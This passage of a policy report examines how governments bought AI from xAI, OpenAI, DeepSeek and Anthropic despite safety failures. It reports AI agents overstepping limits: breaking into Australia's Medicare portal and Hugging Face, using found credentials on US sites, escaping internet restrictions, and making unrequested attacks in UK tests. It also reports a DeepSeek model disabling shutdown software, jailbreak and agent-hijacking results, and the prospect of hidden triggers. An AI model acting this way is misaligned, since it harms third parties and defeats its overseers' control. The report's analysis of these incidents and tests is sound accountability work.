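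Grok's tendency to comply with requests might help in some uses. People who spoke to the Journal said officials found it good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model that refuses to play an enemy commander would be a poor choice for that work. But the Pentagon put Grok on a portal for millions of people doing routine tasks, so its usefulness in war games can't explain the launch.

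Price is an even weaker explanation for agencies choosing Grok, because GSA's other AI vendors also charged a dollar or less. The low price may still have made a bad result easier to overlook, since officials have little spending to justify when a trial is nearly free.

xAI's acceptance of all lawful uses is the best explanation for the February agreement. The Pentagon wanted a replacement for Claude in case its talks with Anthropic failed, and xAI had accepted the terms that Anthropic refused. Here a vendor gained business by agreeing to the buyer's terms while that buyer's own staff were questioning its model's safety. This explanation does not work for the 2025 decisions, however. The Pentagon gave Anthropic and xAI awards of the same size in July that year, and GSA's September deal was mostly about getting civilian agencies to use AI.

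Politics is the explanation with the strongest evidence in GSA's case, because Gruenbaum wrote in an email that the request came from the White House. Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, read the deal as a sign that Trump and Musk were reconciling. Haider (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI Tools Under Fire From US Government*, summarised the Journal's report and described the choice between models as increasingly political. Neither article shows that politics decided every purchase. OpenAI, Google and others won similar deals, and the administration was trying to adopt AI quickly from several companies at once.

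The most plausible account combines these explanations. White House pressure probably hastened GSA's September deal, while the dispute with Anthropic created an opening for xAI on classified systems. By August, the Pentagon wanted several suppliers and was willing to accept imperfect models to move faster, so adding Grok to GenAI.mil suited it. In each case, officials had a reason to proceed whether or not xAI had fixed the faults.

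### The case for suspension and the replies

In October 2025, Public Citizen and other groups asked OMB to suspend federal use of Grok. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch makes the most detailed legal argument for suspension. He argues that OMB's rules treat approval as temporary, so agencies must reconsider it when they learn of new risks and stop using a system whose risks they can't control. In his view, Grok's sexualised images were new evidence of such risks, and earlier warnings had made the failure foreseeable. He describes suspension as ordinary risk management that would require no new law or finding of wrongdoing.

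His claim that agencies could have suspended Grok is well supported, but it is harder to show that they had to. OMB requires agencies to pause or end a use of high-impact AI that misses the minimum requirements, and an assistant that drafts social media posts probably isn't high-impact. The executive order on "unbiased" AI is more relevant to the antisemitic answers, but OMB's memorandum on it excludes national security systems, so it offers little basis for removing Grok from the Pentagon's classified networks.

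Branch also answers three likely objections. He argues that suspending Grok would not prevent the United States from leading in AI, because the suspension concerns only one product. He says it would not be censorship either, since agencies regularly drop vendors that fail to meet their requirements. He answers the complaint that every model has flaws by saying that faults elsewhere don't excuse Grok's. This last reply could be stronger, because a buyer has to compare the products on offer. He could have added that, according to the Journal's sources, the NSA and later reviewers had compared Grok with other models and found it worse in some respects.

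GSA has responded that its process is rigorous and that Grok went through it. In August 2025 it also promised "uncompromising evaluation standards", but it has not published results that would let outsiders check this. In October 2025, Branch called on OMB to release any tests behind GSA's decision.

The Pentagon has said less about safety. When the Journal asked about the warnings, Parnell called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies and said the department was excited to work with it. He did not address the NSA review or the memos from Johnson's team in that statement. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal, and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about Grok's use in government.

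In a letter of 15 March 2026, Warren asked Hegseth for the classified-use agreement and the department's communications with xAI. She also asked whether the Pentagon had required xAI to fix the problems the NSA, GSA and Johnson had raised, and whether it had put Grok through the testing and evaluation normal for other defence purchases. She set a deadline of 30 March, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a reply.

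On 6 July, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again about the eight classified-network agreements. She complained that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about them except that they allowed lawful operational use. In her last question, she asked what internal testing the Pentagon does to compare the accuracy and soundness of different companies' models.

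## OpenAI: safety incidents and continued government use

The warnings about Grok came mostly from unpublished tests, whereas OpenAI's models misbehaved on other people's computers, including government ones. Between June and September 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian health portal and another AI company's systems, and took actions on US federal websites that nobody had asked for. During the same months, the US government expanded its use of OpenAI's products.

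As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the US or Australian government suspended an OpenAI contract or added safety conditions to one because of these incidents. It is unclear whether any British department did.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents and OpenAI's response | Government purchases and responses |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | |
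| July | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 4 August | | GPT-5.6 reported available for US government work |
| By 12 August | OpenAI finds the Medicare incident in its records | |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | |
| 31 August | | Pentagon launches ChatGPT Mil |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | |
| September | | GSA announces a ChatGPT deal to the end of 2028 |
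| 24 September | | Australia makes the breach public and begins a review |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses incidents on US websites and pauses training | |
| 28 September | UK AISI publishes its Astra result; press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 10 November | | Australia announces an AI regulator and mandatory incident reporting |

### The incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for developers to share AI models, while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident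 Technical Report* (2026).

The Medicare incident happened earlier but took longer to become public. OpenAI had given an agent an ordinary research task on medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It retrieved public and non-public data, which OpenAI described as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as calling the impact "relatively minor". Still, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) noted that it may have been the first known case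 of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The agent might have passed the kind of outcome-only test Kapoor warned about. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a similar point in the Straits Times article *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*.

Australian officials did not learn of the incident for almost three months. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Marles had met OpenAI's Sam Altman in California about a week before the email.

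On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also acted unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which summarised a New York Times investigation, described three cases. One agent used login details it had found online to collect public data from the Census Bureau. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it on a forum. In the third, researchers at Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said an agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights website. OpenAI was still investigating that claim. It denied that any incident was a breach and said it had notified the agencies in recent weeks.

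UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on a task inside a full simulation. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity, so neither figure is an estimate for the finished product.

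The comparison is more useful to a buyer than either rate alone, because Astra did this more than four times as often as the model before it, and an agency upgrading should want to know why. The older model's 6.3% rate isn't reassuring either. If each run were independent, ten runs would have about a 48% chance of including at least one such attack.

### What the US government bought

*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that GPT-5.6 models had become available to US agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise. One of those models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. The new models reached agencies inside a product the government had already authorized through FedRAMP. FedRAMP's controls mainly protect the customer's data, so an attack on an outside company during a developer's own test would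 not necessarily breach any of them. Officials may never have had to decide whether the attack mattered.

FedRAMP responded to the attack by warning other companies. Kelley's publication, Nextgov, reported in July that FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, had told vendors that are slow to patch their software to stay out of government. This is sensible advice for companies that an agent might attack, but it puts no pressure on the company whose agents carried out the attack.

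The Pentagon launched ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil on 31 August, the same day as Grok and five days after METR published its findings. Officials had said in December 2025 that ChatGPT would join the portal, so the purchase was well advanced before anything went wrong. Vincent reports that the product supports unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administrative work, mostly through chat, uploaded files and custom assistants. An official told her that the department was moving at "wartime speed". She mentions no delay or extra review after the July attack.

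The Pentagon could have known about the Hugging Face incident by then, but probably not about the Medicare incident. OpenAI had found the Medicare incident almost three weeks before the launch and had not yet told the Australian government. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has said that OpenAI told the Pentagon about it.

GSA had the most room to change course, because its $1 deal with OpenAI was due to expire on 30 September and it had to negotiate a new one. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that the new deal runs to the end of 2028. Agencies pay half the usual price for what they use, with no platform fee or minimum spend. OpenAI's announcement named GPT-6 Astra and promised "strong safeguards". FedScoop describes discounts, staff training and protection for government data, but no condition related to the summer's incidents.

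GSA announced the deal on a Thursday in September, so the announcement came before OpenAI's public disclosure about federal websites on Friday the 25th and AISI's result on the 28th. GSA may not have seen either finding, so it can't be blamed for ignoring them. But the Hugging Face attack had been public for at least six weeks, and there is no sign that GSA delayed the deal's start after the later news.

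The new pricing gives agencies more influence over OpenAI than they had at $1 a year. OpenAI says more than a million government employees already have access. If we assume each uses $10 worth of the service a month, the deal would bring in about $270 million over its 27 months. Even that would be somewhat less than the $333 million needed to justify a fix in the earlier example, which assumed a 10% chance of losing the sale.

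Agencies have no minimum spend, so an official worried about safety can stop using the product. Some agencies may therefore have cut back even though no suspensions were announced. But if agencies reduce their use without saying why, OpenAI may not learn that safety was the reason.

The agencies whose websites were involved commented on their data but did not discuss their purchases. The SEC said it knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. Those were natural responses to being asked about a break-in, but an agency deciding whether to keep a supplier would also want to know why the agents had used credentials they had found or published data without instructions.

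### Why Australia legislated instead

Australia complained much more strongly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable" and told Altman of his "extreme concern". His government could also have used its position as a customer. iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings* mentions that the Home Affairs Department had cleared OpenAI's products for use with official government information. In a briefing printed in June, Australia's Department of Finance (2026) listed OpenAI as one of three model suppliers for an AI training platform that more than 3,900 public servants had used. Startup Daily had also reported a new public-sector contract for the company. Suspending the clearance would have been a quick way to demand answers without a new law.

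The government treated the incident as a problem of cybersecurity and regulation. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led an urgent review covering incident reporting, coordination between agencies, companies' obligations to share information, criminal and civil law, and the protection of government networks. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* does not list procurement as a topic. Ministers also ordered departments to check their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

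On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. He announced a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties, and said companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government would also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its models from causing harm. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

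HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for what happened in June, and that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

A parliamentary committee proposed a form of leverage similar to procurement. In an October letter to Albanese, it said companies should be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give the country's security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Companies would have to submit to testing to get Australian land and electricity for their data centres. The letter also recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. The committee's final report said these evaluators should have "employee-like access"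 and suggested that companies training elsewhere could meet the requirements through other countries' AI safety institutes. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) points out that these recommendations do not change the law by themselves.

Australia had reasons not to threaten its contracts. Albanese was courting AI investment, and Marles argued after the review that the country had to engage with the leading companies if it wanted to influence them. Legislation would also cover more developers, including those that sell nothing to the government. The intrusion was unrelated to any service Australia was buying, so its contract managers probably had no breach to act on.

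Switching suppliers might not have helped much. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had checked hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian websites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). But Hindustan Times described other incidents involving agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google. A buyer's threat to move to a safer vendor is weak when all the main vendors have had similar failures.

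### Was it the same product?

Governments could reasonably defend continuing to buy from OpenAI because the systems that misbehaved were not the ones their staff were using. PM&C described the model in the Medicare case as "non-public". It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was working on the open internet. A benefits agency that uses ChatGPT to summarise claims, without giving it access to websites or other software, can't have the same accident. If agencies dropped a vendor whenever an experimental model failed, vendors would have a reason to run fewer experiments or to keep quiet about the results.

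This defence works best for Medicare. It is less convincing for Hugging Face, because agencies received GPT-5.6 soon after one of the GPT-5.6 models took part in the attack. The version sold to agencies may have had filters and restrictions that the test version lacked. AISI's result suggests that these might not be enough, because filters that look for harmful requests may miss an attack the user never requested. Filters that inspect the model's actions could catch it, but a test with the filters switched off doesn't show how often they would.

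Government products will also probably become more like the systems that misbehaved. The Pentagon said it would add features to ChatGPT Mil over time, and GSA's deal covers OpenAI's models across several cloud marketplaces, where agencies can build their own tools. A limited chat assistant may be safe to approve in August, but that approval should not automatically extend to an agent introduced by the following spring that can browse and run code.

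The defence also doesn't address how OpenAI handled the incidents. A buyer depends on its vendor to report faults, whichever model has them, and OpenAI took about four weeks to notify Australia after documenting the breach. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the inquiry in October that the response had not been good enough. He said the company now monitored models live during tests, which had let it report a separate unauthorised access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

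That would meet the 72-hour deadline in GSA's October clause. But the clause covers material violations of the contract, and an internal research agent breaking into someone else's website probably isn't one. A US agency that wanted to hear about such incidents would have to require the company to report them separately.

### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI restricted itself in ways that none of its government customers is known to have demanded. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on models it was preparing to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. On 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed federal websites, OpenAI stopped training its latest models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI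 pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* reports that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

In the second pause, OpenAI said it would stop "evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" as well as training for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). GSA's new deal was due to begin the following week, so agencies might reasonably have asked whether the pause included any model they were about to use.

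OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relayed a BBC report, noted that the delay came within days of the news about the Australian breach.

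Fear of losing government customers is a poor explanation for the two pauses. No government customer is known to have threatened to leave, and the largest had just agreed to a deal of more than two years. The pauses also affected OpenAI's future models more than the products its customers were already paying for.

Regulation is a more plausible explanation for the pauses. US lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and Australia had complained publicly two days before the September pause. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting, so it was clearly paying attention to what governments might require. But the first pause came before Australia knew about the breach, and President Trump said after the second that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI had little reason to expect an immediate federal crackdown.

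The timing of the second pause best fits OpenAI's own need to control its models. According to Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access on 20 September, five days before the pause. OpenAI stopped that run and then extended the halt. Its failure to contain the agent gave it good reason to stop, whatever its customers thought. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the summer's incidents on federal websites, which would give public pressure a larger role. Both the need for control and public pressure could have contributed.

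A commercial motive is more plausible for GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that exceeds its authority could delete a customer's files or send the customer's data to the wrong person, and businesses and agencies would blame OpenAI. OpenAI may have expected to lose customers over the model, but there is no public evidence that a government buyer had seen the test results or influenced the decision.

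## DeepSeek: bans on Chinese models and the tests that followed

Governments kept buying from OpenAI after its agents broke into other people's systems, but many banned their staff from using DeepSeek. This Chinese company unsettled the AI industry in January 2025 with a cheap and capable chatbot. Customers can use DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to servers in China. Because the company also publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), they can instead download a model and run it on other machines.

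The first bans on DeepSeek's models came months before the US government published its safety tests of them, and officials gave reasons other than bad test results. So although the models did very badly in those tests and in others, the bans don't prove that bad results make a vendor lose government customers.

### The first bans

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, banned DeepSeek in January 2025, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. In March, the Commerce Department told its staff not to use it. CAISI, which is part of Commerce, did not publish its evaluation of DeepSeek until six months later.

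On 4 February, Stephanie Foster, the secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products and block access to them. After considering "threat and risk analysis", she found "an unacceptable level of security risk", according to Dawn's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices* (2025). SBS's *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government devices* reported that the information behind the order came from Australia's intelligence agencies. HR Career noted that the order cited concerns about DeepSeek's data collection and about foreign government influence that could conflict with Australian law.

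South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek the same month because they feared data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Because of possible security risks, Taiwan, Belgium and Italy also barred officials from using it. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) lists four more countries with restrictions.

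Australian officials could have known about one very bad test result. On 31 January, four days before Foster's order, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that all 50 of the common jailbreak prompts they tried on DeepSeek's R1 model had worked, according to Fortune (2025). Fifty prompts is a small test, but even a model that blocked one such prompt in ten would have had only about a 0.5% chance of failing all 50 (0.9^50), assuming each attempt was independent.

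Foster's analysis is not public, so it may have included this result, but her department's other orders suggest that the result would have made little difference. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* also include a restriction on TikTok in 2023 and a ban on Kaspersky, a Russian security company, 17 days after the DeepSeek order. In February 2026, the department responded to vulnerabilities in networking systems made by Cisco, an American company, by telling agencies to find the systems, update them and check for intrusions. It did not tell them to remove Cisco's products. A vendor can patch a software flaw more easily than it can change which government has power over it, so the difference in treatment suggests that Australia was responding to DeepSeek's origin.

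Other buyers copied the order without doing their own tests. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* cites the federal finding of unacceptable risk as its starting point and applies to products that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly". A ban on a named company is easy to copy because officials can apply it without testing expertise.

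### CAISI's evaluation

CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

Two of the results concerned security. The first was for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The second was for overtly malicious requests, which CAISI sent to the models with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the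 three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of these requests, and the American models complied with 8%.

The hijacking ratio is less informative than the jailbreak figures because it gives no rates. "12 times as likely to fail" could mean a failure rate of 12% compared with 1%, or 96% compared with 8%. The benefits agency with an assistant that reads claimants' documents would need to know a model's actual failure rate before buying it.

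CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights instead of through the company's own service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The results therefore describe a model that an agency runs on its own servers, while most of the early bans were driven by the fear of prompts going to China. The bans and the tests were mostly about different products. An agency with strict data rules could have largely removed that fear by hosting R1-0528 itself, but the model would have been no better at resisting the jailbreak CAISI used.

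The government presented the evaluation as part of a contest with China. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's report called the models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). This framing is a reason to check CAISI's method carefully, although its later reports contain several findings that favour Chinese developers.

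### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI's next two evaluations contained little about safety. In December 2025, CAISI reported on the abilities, censorship and popularity of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found an American model that cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best. The report gave no jailbreak or hijacking results, so buyers could not tell from it whether DeepSeek had improved on the 94%.

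CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) has the most detailed security tests. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is another Chinese developer. CAISI gave the model a simulated workspace and hid attacks with four different malicious goals in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of model, goal and hiding place, it tried 31 public attacks on practice scenarios, then measured how often the strongest one worked on new scenarios. This imitates an attacker who experiments before choosing a method, and it stops a model from looking safe just because the testers picked an attack it resists.

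None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It withstood more rounds of automated attacks tailored to it than the other open-weight models did, though fewer than the closed American ones. The comparison group included a DeepSeek V4 model. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even when CAISI added a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

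CAISI acknowledged that it tested the American models as the public gets them, with any filters the developer had added, but ran the Chinese models without extra filters, as someone hosting them would receive them. It also warned that results from the developers' own online services might differ, especially for security. This setup suits an agency that plans to download a model and use it unmodified. It is less fair to a vendor that sells GLM-5.2 with its own filters, and it makes it hard to know how much of the American advantage comes from training.

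The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's newer model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The result was preliminary, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing company that tests AI safety, examined DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October through DeepSeek's public service. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. When testers warned that a shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when they told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Most of the tests examined how an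 agent behaves on its own, so the results can't be compared with CAISI's jailbreak rates to measure improvement.

### What the later bans were based on

| Date | Bans and restrictions | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Pentagon's network agency bans DeepSeek | Cisco and University of Pennsylvania jailbreak DeepSeek R1 |
| February 2025 | Australia and South Korean ministries block DeepSeek | |
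| March 2025 | US Commerce Department tells staff not to use DeepSeek | |
| September 2025 | | CAISI evaluates three DeepSeek models |
| December 2025 | US defence law bars DeepSeek and other covered AI | CAISI evaluates Kimi K2 Thinking |
| May 2026 | | CAISI evaluates DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issues its order against DeepSeek | CAISI assesses GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, Kimi K3 |
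| October 2026 | DHS publishes the order | Fangcun tests DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

Congress wrote the strictest ban into section 1532 of the annual defence law for 2026. It gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI made by DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, and barred contractors from using such systems in Pentagon work, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. The ban also covers other AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The defence secretary can waive it case by case for purposes such as scientific research. The same law restricts intelligence agencies' use of DeepSeek.

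CAISI had published its evaluation ten weeks earlier, and it may have won votes for the ban. But Congress defined the banned systems by who made or controlled them, regardless of how they performed. The ban would therefore cover a Chinese model even if it resisted every jailbreak, and being as weak as R1-0528 would not bring an American model under it. The law firm Freshfields compared the provision to the 2019 ban on Huawei telecommunications equipment.

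On 24 July 2026, DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). It published the order in October. Secretary Markwayne Mullin's main concern was again data. He wrote that DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, where the government has wide powers to demand it, and that prompts from federal staff could give Chinese intelligence useful information. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* pointed out that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

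Mullin did cite some technical faults. DHS said that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and cited outside research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. CAISI's hijacking result would have been stronger evidence about the models themselves, but accounts of the order from law firms and the press do not mention it. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

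DHS named only DeepSeek, although CyberScoop noted that Moonshot's and Alibaba's models had also worried national security officials. Poor safety results don't explain the choice, because UK AISI and CAISI had reported the day before the order that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed to stop offensive cyber work. Their report came too late to influence the July decision, but DHS had not announced a similar order against Moonshot when it published the DeepSeek order in October.

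### Whether a better score could have reversed a ban

Under Section 1532, a vendor cannot get the ban lifted by doing well on tests. The DHS order is slightly more flexible. An agency can request an exception if it explains why it needs the product, such as for a mission-critical function, and how it will reduce the risk. The secretary must also review the order every year. A good score on hijacking tests could help in an exception request or the annual review, but it would not resolve the objection about Chinese law.

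This matters for the deterrence condition, *p* × *L* > *C*, which assumed that a fix would save the sale. If a fix only changes the chance of losing the sale from *p*₀ to *p*₁, it is worthwhile when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*.

If a fix cut an American vendor's chance of losing a contract from 50% to 10%, it would be worth 40% of the contract. DeepSeek's chance of losing a Pentagon contract is close to 100% with or without the fix, so the fix is worth almost nothing there, however large the contract is. A ban based on origin can protect the buyer, but it removes the buyer's influence over the model's safety. If Fangcun is right that DeepSeek's controls have improved, the company had some other reason to improve them.

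Buyers can still have good reason to refuse a model because of its origin. A developer acting for a hostile government could train a model to behave well until its input contained a particular trigger, and testers who did not know the trigger could easily miss the problem. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said in a November 2026 joint report with the House's China committee that Chinese models can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". They would probably not trust a good score. China's foreign ministry objected that the DHS order over-generalised national security. None of the published tests described here found a hidden trigger, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

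### DeepSeek's use after the bans

DeepSeek became much more popular while governments were banning it. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, though from a low baseline because R1 had only just appeared. In the week after its release on 17 October 2026, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, and processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, the units of text that models read and write. DHS published its ban that same week.

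These figures cover users worldwide, so DeepSeek may still have lost some business in the United States. Federal contractors now have good reason to avoid it. Those whose contracts include the relevant clause must look for DeepSeek products in their civilian contract work and report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The rule also covers products that other companies built with DeepSeek's models. These may be hard to identify because, as the House committees observed, anyone can download, adapt and rename an open-weight model.

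The committees found that American companies were already using Chinese open-weight models widely because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They compared this to small and rural American phone carriers' use of Huawei equipment. A House committee had warned about the equipment in 2012, but the carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier.

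Bans on official devices also do not stop attackers from using DeepSeek's models. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the committees. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek's service 19 months earlier, but those blocks did not apply to the attacker.

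## Anthropic: exclusion from Pentagon contracts after a dispute over usage limits

Governments that banned DeepSeek objected mainly to its origin. Anthropic is an American company, and the Pentagon had cleared it for top-secret work and praised its model, Claude. Hegseth nevertheless excluded the company from contracts in March 2026, after it refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes. He did not cite a bad red-team result, though Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for one of those purposes.

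### The contract and its two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic got its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

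Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave its commercial customers. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the military's prompts.

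In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", so that only the law would limit what the military could do with the model. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. GSA proposed a similar licence for civilian agencies in March.

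Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei thought AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very serious. He said both limits reflected what the company had learned from training and testing its models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes".

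Amodei was therefore giving a government buyer unfavourable information about his own product that a vendor worried about losing the sale might have withheld. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied that it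 was essential.

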